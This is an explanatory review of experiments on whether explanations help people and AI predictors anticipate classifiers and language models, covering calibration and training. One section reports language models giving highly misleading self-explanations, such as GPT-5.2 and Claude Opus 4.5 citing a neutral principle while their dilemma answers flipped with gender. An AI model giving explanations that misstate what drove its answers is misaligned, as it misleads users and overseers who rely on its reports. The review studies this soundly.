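Here d is the distance between the two cases on the attributes the person attends to, α is how sharply the person distinguishes similar cases, and t is the time since the person saw the remembered case. The probability of predicting a class is that class's share of the total pull. Suppose α is 10 and someone remembers two wines. A type 1 wine at distance 0.1, seen four time steps ago, has a pull of 0.18. A type 2 wine at distance 0.3, seen one step ago, has a pull of 0.05. The person will then predict type 1 about 79 percent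 of the time. The model represents forgetting by dropping cases that have faded below a threshold.

For people who add up the evidence, the probability of choosing type 2 depends on the size of the total. If the evidence favors type 2 by 0.1, a person with a sensitivity of 2.8, about the average in the study, will choose type 2 only 57 percent of the time, because the two sides are nearly balanced.

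The researchers then recruited 335 online participants, who practiced on ten cases with feedback and made 36 test predictions in each of two sessions, half of them without explanations. For each set of 18 predictions, the researchers fitted each strategy's parameters to the person's answers and chose the strategy that matched best after a penalty for extra parameters. Like judgmental bootstrapping, this fits a model to people's judgments, but the aim here is to reproduce their mistakes as well.

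In the attribution condition, the fitted models gave people's actual choices an average probability of about 73 percent, compared with about 65 percent for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. After the penalty for extra parameters, however, two of the three ordinary models fit better in that condition. Simulated participants also matched human accuracy very closely across conditions, but their parameters were fitted to the same people, so this doesn't show that the models can predict new people's choices.

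The human results are informative without the models:

| Explanation in practice | Explanation in test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Importance | None | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Attribution | None | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance | Importance | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Attribution | Attribution | 86% | 95% | 84% |

Attributions made people's predictions much more accurate while they could see them, mainly because of leakage. The attributions were shown as bars pointing toward one class or the other, so people could nearly work out the classifier's answer by adding them up. On the forest data, people were right 95 percent of the time with the bars and 57 percent without them. Without the bars, they did about as well as people who had never seen an explanation, so they had apparently learned to read the bars without learning anything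 about the classifier.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that practicing with explanations also helped people who were later tested without them. In their results for each data set, however, only the difference for importance scores on wine was statistically significant, out of six. They assigned only about one participant in seven to the group that never saw explanations, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. The most promising sign of one is the difference for income after practice with attributions, which was about 11 points before rounding.

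When people saw importance scores, those who added up the evidence were the most accurate, and those who ignored the scores were the least. In 22 to 35 percent of these sessions, people's answers fit the strategy of ignoring the scores. People chose their own strategies, and the better reasoners may have chosen the better one, so teaching everyone to add up the evidence might not help. The researchers also inferred each strategy from the same answers they scored for accuracy.

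### Which explanations helped, and whether people could tell

Explanations mostly helped when people could easily use them to make a prediction. The two-feature formula and the attribution bars required only simple arithmetic. The eight-feature formula required too much arithmetic, and people had to remember too much in Hase and Bansal's forward test. The kind of data probably mattered too. An attribute like age appears in every row of a table, so what a person learns about it in one case may apply to the next, but a person learns little from a word's weight in one review about the word that replaces it.

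The same ease can make a gain misleading, as in the forest data. The two-feature formula is better evidence that an explanation can teach people something they retain. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who had seen this formula gave price estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, probably because they had memorized what a bathroom and a square foot were worth. For models too complicated to memorize, the results from Chandrasekaran's workers suggest that people may learn more from checking their guesses against the model's answers than from the explanations available at the time.

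People's ratings of explanations did not reliably predict which ones helped them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. On tabular data, LIME got the highest rating (5.4) and produced the largest gain in accuracy, but the composite method came second (5.1) and produced almost none. For individual predictions, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. Higher ratings may therefore go with slightly better predictions, but the study found no evidence that they do.

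Confidence was no better as a guide. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature one, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. In the study by Lage and colleagues, people rated a set of rules as harder to use when it took them longer, even though added complexity had no measurable effect on their accuracy. The participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they had a reason to prefer rules that saved time.

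## Experiments in which people predict language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose, so people who predict it don't have to read coefficients or highlighted pixels. But the prose explains one answer, and the reader has to work out what it implies about other questions. Chen and colleagues were the first to test free-form explanations this way, in work that appeared in 2023 and reached a conference in 2024. They wanted an explanation to give readers correct expectations, and to do so for a wide range of questions, so they used two measures:

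- Precision is the share of predictable follow-up questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of predictable questions.

One of their similarity measures divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". Suppose the explanation about the BLT leads to the questions "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" They share three words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca") out of six, so their similarity is 0.5 and the generality is also 0.5. Adding a question about bacon in Jakarta would raise the generality.

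GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Three online workers then judged each question, after passing an exam on which they had to get at least 9 of 11 items right. They correctly predicted about 77 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and 81 to 84 percent of GPT-4's, counting only questions they considered predictable. (These are the results that lack a baseline without explanations.)

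Precision depends partly on whether the reader and the model believe the same things, so some of the failures may not be due to the explanation. Suppose a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, and the follow-up question is whether pigs can. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict yes, but a model that wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores may answer no without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own knowledge for anything the explanation didn't cover, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would have taken too long.

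In their most discussed result, Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between an explanation's precision and its plausibility, which people judged by rating how factually correct and coherent the explanation was. Different people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.39. The researchers concluded that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict. This is probably right, but the test may have been too noisy to detect a modest relationship. With about six predictable questions per explanation, an explanation whose true precision is 80 percent will typically score about 16 points too high or too low.

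### Twenty-eight volunteers and GPT-4

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers first without explanations and then with them. The volunteers had to guess every time. They were university students who read English well, and 18 of them used language models heavily, so unfamiliarity with chatbots is unlikely to explain the results.

The researchers changed each of 50 yes-or-no questions in seven ways. For three of the changes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote a follow-up question. The other four followed fixed rules inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation. One rule reversed a condition, for example by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 meters higher. Another added a supporting fact or two. A third replaced a key term with a related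 one, and the fourth changed a word of quantity, as when "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
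| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the two sets of 700 predictions as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the explanations may have had no effect. Practice could also explain the gain, since the phase with explanations came second. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as AI predictors, which is too strong for these results. The volunteers did become much more confident.

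The effect of explanations also varied with the kind of question. On the three sets that language models wrote, people were right about 53 percent of the time with or without explanations, hardly better than guessing. The models had been instructed to write questions whose answers someone could confidently guess from the original answer, but human readers evidently could not do so. On the other four sets, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 71.5 percent with explanations.

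When the researchers reversed a condition, the volunteers scored 36 percent on 100 questions, which is worse than chance. Random guessing would rarely produce a score that low, so the volunteers must have shared some wrong expectation about how GPT-4 responds to such changes. The explanations did little to correct it, perhaps because an explanation of the original answer seldom mentions the condition that the next question changes. One volunteer noted that GPT-4 had qualified a claim with "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800 after a condition changed.

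The volunteers' written comments show that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students. Other follow-up questions were so close to the original that people expected the same answer, and the explanation added nothing. In a few cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct guess, as with the comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs.

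### Why the AI predictors gained more

Explanations appeared to help the AI predictors in the same paper far more than they helped the volunteers. They raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, averaged over three target models and all seven kinds of question. But unlike the volunteers, these predictors could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer. An explanation could therefore raise the score just by getting the predictor to answer.

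We can separate the two effects, because

Score = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote. When GPT-3.5 had step-by-step reasoning to read, it attempted 91 percent of the questions instead of 57 percent, but its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 84 to 88 percent. Its score rose from 48 to 81 percent. If it had guessed at random on the questions it declined, as a volunteer with no idea would have, its score would have risen from about 69 to 85 percent, a gain of about 16 points instead of 33.

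Even this corrected gain is much larger than the volunteers' one-point gain on questions from the same source, and the AI predictor also started from a much higher baseline. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so GPT-3.5 could often answer the trivia question itself and predict that GPT-4 would give the same answer. The AI predictor and the volunteers made the same prediction on only about 60 percent of the items that both judged. With two possible answers, that is weak agreement, which is a reason not to treat the AI predictors' gains as an estimate of people's gains.

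Explanations also made the AI predictors less likely to repeat the target model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. When it was wrong, the drop was 20 to 30 points for GPT-4's explanations and follow-up questions written by language models. Hong and Roth treat this drop as a desirable correction, but the predictor's task is to match GPT-4, so it is desirable only if GPT-4 changes its answer too. A model that got one question wrong may well get a similar one wrong.

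### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence. Their 18 target models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with open-weight models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. Each explained its answers to yes-or-no problems, such as whether a patient's breast cancer would return, an employee would soon quit, or a car should swerve. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven published data sets. Except in the moral dilemmas, the cases in a pair differed in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain. Because both cases were real entries in the data, the second was usually realistic.

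All five predictors were language models, although Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the metric in an online summary as testing whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behavior.

On average across data sets and predictors, the explanations improved accuracy for every target model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Hong and Roth's volunteers had a normalized gain of about 5 percent, but on quite different questions. Very small models gave poor explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not give clearly better ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a normalized gain of 28 percent, less than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Letting GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little or no difference.

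Part of the gain may come from the kind of data. Every dataset except the moral dilemmas consisted of table rows turned into sentences, so both cases in a pair described the same attributes. An explanation that one patient's age mattered therefore applies directly to the next patient. Explanations also helped Hase and Bansal's students more with tabular data than with text. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where those from every Gemma 3 model and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. The normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30 percent.

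Another part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting the target model to change its answer. When the model kept its original answer, explanations reduced how often the weakest predictor wrongly predicted a change from 39 to 20 percent, and how often the strongest did so from 17 to 12 percent. The explanations might have revealed what influences the model's answers, but they might also just have made the original answer look well founded, and so more likely to be kept. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations mostly had the opposite effect and made predictors less likely to predict the original answer.

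The explanations could have improved predictions much more, since the target models' inconsistency accounted for only some of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues point out that explanations from a perfectly faithful model would also indicate when the model might have answered differently, which they never observed.

### The advantage of self-explanations

When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior slightly more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were more capable. If any sensible explanation had helped equally, the improvement would have shown little about whether models can describe themselves.

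For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Claude's.

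A model's access to the private reasoning it produced before answering may explain part of its advantage, but not all of it. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five families. When the researchers turned off reasoning in GPT-5.2, its advantage over Claude's explanations was 8.9 points of normalized gain, at least as large as with reasoning on.

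Mayne and colleagues take the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. In their summary, they also mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own behavior during training. There may be an even simpler one. A model that tends to treat job tenure as important will probably mention tenure when asked to explain a decision, and will probably give weight to tenure in the next case. Its explanation would then predict its behavior better than an outsider's, even if the model hadn't inspected how it reached the first answer. The source of the advantage doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to predict the model, but it does to anyone who hopes that a model will report influences it wouldn't normally mention.

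### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of them make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader who believed GPT-5.2's explanation would expect it to let the car continue again, but it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Neither model's explanation mentioned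 gender.

The rates of misleading explanations probably overstate how often the explanation caused the errors. The definition requires all five predictors to be wrong with the explanation, but it doesn't require that any of them would have been right without it. Some cases may have been hard to predict anyway, and if a target model answers inconsistently, all five predictors will sometimes be wrong about it.

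The researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given detail changed and when it stayed the same. In the income data, changing someone's race, sex or age didn't affect the rate, so the wider data don't support the idea, which the gender example might suggest, that models hide their social biases. Changing the person's education raised the rate by 40 to 60 percent. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised it by 83 percent, while changing the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most, didn't affect it. Models seem to have trouble describing how they use certain task-relevant facts, and these aren't simply the facts that most affect their answers.

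### Sentences, single words and reasoning steps

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared models' self-explanations with verbalized feature attributions, which are sentences stating which parts of the input most influenced the answer. Three small open-weight models answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini read the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. It had to give the answer's exact wording or predict that the model would decline to answer, so blind guessing would not have helped.

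The researchers used a program to find the influential parts of a passage by altering it piece by piece and recording how the model's answer changed. They inserted the result into a fixed template, or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
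|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Naming the most influential sentence helped several times as much as the model's own justification, while naming a single word didn't help at all. Rewriting the attributions in fluent prose removed most of their benefit, so a more fluent explanation isn't necessarily more informative. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, step-by-step reasoning was again the most useful, and the most influential sentence was the best of the attributions.

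Step-by-step reasoning produces a large gain partly because it gives the predictor information about the passage. Hong and Roth give the example of a follow-up question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but the reasoning had already nearly answered the question. Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model. This is consistent with the modest advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' data.

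Other studies did not find that reasoning helps predictors more than justifications do. Chen and colleagues found little difference, and in Hong and Roth's January experiment AI predictors gained slightly more from justifications. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped more than their raw reasoning. Predictors may have had trouble picking out the relevant parts of the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the final explanations. The studies differ in their tasks, models and prompts, and they give no general reason to prefer either form.

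### People checking a model's reasoning

Long reasoning is probably harder for people than for AI predictors, but none of these studies compared how well people predict a model from different formats of reasoning. The closest experiment tested whether people could find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and present each solution in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through announcements in university classes looked for errors and said which format they liked best.

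| Format | People who liked it best | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
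| General template, then solution | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures of error-finding. With the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, people missed or misplaced more than two-fifths of the planted errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them check the work. The evidence for this mismatch is fairly weak, since only two more people preferred the plan format than preferred step-by-step reasoning. Each participant also searched for errors only once in each format, so the differences in false alarms depend on a few answers. The difference in locating errors is larger and more convincing, but the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, which makes comparisons with those two harder to interpret.

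Finding an error in a model's reasoning takes different knowledge from predicting what the model will do. Someone can spot a wrong multiplication without knowing whether GPT-5 would repeat it. Still, both tasks require people to extract something specific from the reasoning, and extra structure did not reliably help them do so.

Showing people more of the reasoning also doesn't necessarily improve their own answers. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten reasoning problems like those on a law-school admission test. Some saw only a language model's answer, some read its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People with the summary solved the problems about as well as people who saw only the answer.

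## Confidence, calibration and calibration training

The volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5 on average before they saw GPT-4's explanations and at 4.38 afterwards, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. They evidently felt that they had learned something, but people can feel that they understand a system and still predict it poorly. Calibration is different from both understanding and accuracy, because it measures how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 63 percent confident and right 63 percent of the time is calibrated, even if they understand little about the system.

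Suppose that someone gets a share a of yes-or-no predictions right and states the same confidence c every time. Their Brier score is

B = a × (1 − c)² + (1 − a) × c² = (c − a)² + a × (1 − a)

The first term on the right is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when c equals a. The second term depends only on accuracy. A person who is right 63 percent of the time but claims 92 percent confidence scores about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Claiming 63 percent would lower the score to 0.23 with the same guesses.

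People are surer of some predictions than of others, so it also matters whether they are surer of the ones that turn out right. Psychologists call this ability discrimination or resolution. A user without it can't tell which predictions to act on, even if their average confidence matches their accuracy.

### Oskamp's experiment

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy as they learn more about a patient. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd, each with five possible answers, and gave the probability that each of their choices was right, from 20 percent (a guess) to 100 percent.

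| After reading about | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd's present situation | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| High school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25, and the psychologists did no better than the students. The judges changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second part and about 8 after the fourth, but the new answers were hardly better than the old ones.

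The test was extremely hard, which accounts for some of the overconfidence. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found that people were overconfident when comparisons were difficult and underconfident when they were easy, as earlier researchers had found for general knowledge. The same judges might have looked well calibrated on easier questions about Kidd. But difficulty doesn't explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy grew, since the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed.

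Oskamp's judges assessed a patient and Hong and Roth's volunteers assessed a language model, but in both studies people who received more material became more confident and improved little. The studies measured confidence differently, however. Oskamp's judges stated probabilities, which we can compare directly with the share of correct answers. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated, before guessing, how confident they were that they could "reason about" the robot's answer, which is partly a rating of their own understanding.

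The volunteers probably became more overconfident, but we can't tell by how much without knowing what probabilities their ratings stood for. Volunteers were told to choose 1 if they really couldn't predict the answer, so a 1 should stand for 50 percent. If a 5 means certainty and the ratings between are evenly spaced, average confidence rose from about 78 to 92 percent, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 16 points to 29. If a 5 means only 80 percent, the gap grew from 5 points to 12. With even spacing, the gap grew as long as a 5 means more than about 57 percent.

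Neither experiment had a group that answered the questions again without new material, so familiarity may have raised confidence in both. Hong and Roth also report confidence only as an overall average, so we can't tell whether it rose as much on the follow-up questions written by language models, where the explanations didn't improve accuracy. A similar rise on those questions would be the closest match to the Kidd result.

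### Two illusions

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for the unwarranted confidence people feel when a prediction fits the information well. For example, a description that matches the stereotype of a librarian makes people sure the person is a librarian, even if they know the description is unreliable. Kahneman had experienced this illusion himself when assessing officer candidates in the Israeli army.

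People find consistent information especially persuasive, although it can be less useful. Suppose two cues each have a correlation of 0.4 with an outcome. If the cues are uncorrelated, their best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, that figure is only 0.42, because the second cue mostly repeats the first. Yet the correlated cues will agree more often and so form a more coherent picture. An explanation that gives one reason in three wordings might persuade readers in the same way.

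The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

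Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their ratings because trying to explain anything reminds them how hard explaining is, rather than because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge.

### Testing the illusion with AI explanations

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a model that estimated borrowers' risk of defaulting on a loan. The explanations were Shapley values, which show how much each feature, such as education or credit history, contributed to the difference between a borrower's estimated risk and the average. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with cells shaded red if the feature raised the risk and blue if it lowered it. They could also invent a borrower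 and see the model's estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator watching by video, and 107 online workers took part alone. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
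| After predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's estimate within a range of 20 percentage points, and two asked which of three borrowers the model considered most or least risky. People working alone got 2.66 right on average and those with a moderator got 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

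Chromik and colleagues concluded that people without technical training are subject to the illusion of explanatory depth. The evidence is clearest for the moderated group, whose ratings of their own understanding dropped when they had to describe the model in writing. The online workers' ratings barely changed after that task, perhaps because they put in less effort. They spent about four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with ten for the moderated group. Their ratings dropped only when they saw their results. Getting about three questions out of eight right gave them good reason to lower their ratings, so this drop shows ordinary overconfidence corrected by feedback.

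The online workers also rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanation. A 4 on this scale meant understanding the relative importance of the features, so the rating was high for people who had spent only a few minutes with a table of estimates. Seeing explanations raised it by 0.42. Everyone who took the prediction test had already seen explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations improved predictions.

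People can also be confident about things that an explanation leaves open. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease. One was a chart of how important each biomarker is to the model overall, which doesn't reveal how much each one mattered for a particular patient. About 68 percent of people correctly read what the chart showed. But for each of the four kinds, at most 39 percent recognized what the explanation left out, and those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who noticed its limits. Some of this difference may be because people who felt unsure were more inclined to answer that the explanation left the matter open.

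This kind of over-reading could easily make people's predictions of a language model's behavior worse. A self-explanation covers one answer, and a reader who treats it as a general rule will feel sure about questions the explanation doesn't settle.

### How wording and length affect confidence

Hong and Roth's volunteers read both step-by-step reasoning and justifications from GPT-4, but a single average for confidence can't show which features of the explanations made readers more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the wording and length of explanations and compared the effects. But their 301 participants estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct, which doesn't require predicting what the model will say next. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and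 GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigned to its own answer. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75 to 78 percent of the time. The estimates of people who had read the model's ordinary explanations were higher for the correct one 59 to 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

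On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to a chatbot's performance on everyday questions would naturally expect a higher score.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. It also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that people were more confident in a right answer than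 in a wrong one was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest version, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

Question selection can't explain the effect of length, because each question appeared about equally often in every style. Length could plausibly have contributed to Hong and Roth's result, since their second phase added a paragraph to every item. Testing this would require giving readers long and short explanations with the same useful content.

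Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, so recognizing a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants departed from the model's answer 18 percent of the time. In those cases, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model.

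Honest statements of uncertainty might also help people predict a model's next answer, because a model that was unsure about one question may be more likely to answer a similar one differently. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments.

### What calibration training consists of

The alternative to changing the explanations is to train the people who read them. In calibration training, people answer practice questions and state how likely each answer is to be right. The trainer groups the answers by stated confidence and shows them how many in each group were correct. For example, someone who gave 40 answers with 90 percent confidence and got 28 right learns that they were right only 70 percent of the time. Feedback often includes a score such as the Brier score, which rewards people for stating the probabilities they actually believe. Some programs also teach people to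 start from a base rate and adjust it for the case at hand.

In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether intensive practice improves calibration. Their trainees completed 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not to two others.

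The speed of the improvement suggests that trainees mostly learned to state less extreme probabilities. That would explain why the skill transferred unevenly. A person who has learned on hard questions to say 65 percent instead of 85 will be underconfident on easy ones, where 85 percent was about right. Similarly, someone trained on a language model's answers to trick questions might underestimate its accuracy at arithmetic.

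The Good Judgment Project tested much shorter training on a larger scale. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts. Training in probabilistic reasoning taught them to find base rates from comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases, and to average several estimates when they had them. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the training improved both calibration and resolution over the first two years, and that working in teams also helped. Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the training through all four years. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent relative to untrained forecasters. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without training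 would therefore score about 0.18 or 0.19 with it.

The gain was small, but it took little effort to produce and appeared on questions written after the volunteers were trained. This makes it better evidence of transfer than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, at least within world politics. The difference may be due to what the two programs taught. Practice with feedback corrects how people use the probability scale, while looking for a comparison class is a method people can apply to new subjects. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the training were responsible for the gain.

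Both approaches could help people predict AI systems. Useful base rates would include how often a model's answer is yes and how often its answer changes when one detail of a question changes. Feedback could even improve accuracy. On Hong and Roth's questions with a reversed condition, the volunteers did worse than chance, so the opposite guesses would have been 64 percent accurate.

### Feedback on forecasts of AI behavior

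The closest thing to calibration training for people predicting a language model is an online game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), which asks players for the probability that GPT-4 will answer a question correctly. The 28 questions range from the capital of France to chess moves and crossword clues. At the end, players learn whether they were over- or underconfident, how they compare with others, and how much better they would have scored with better calibration.

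The game uses log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the player gave to what actually happened. Answering 50 percent every time gives a loss of 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the average loss of other players is higher than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, all except the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average over all the questions is about 1.40, twice the loss from always answering 50 percent.

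The typical player may still have done better than a coin flip, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A player who gives a probability of 0.1 percent to the actual outcome loses 6.9 points. If four players in five were almost certain and right, and the fifth made this mistake, the average loss would still be about 1.4. Carlini also invites players to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the existing questions may be surprising too, and we would expect overconfidence on such a set.

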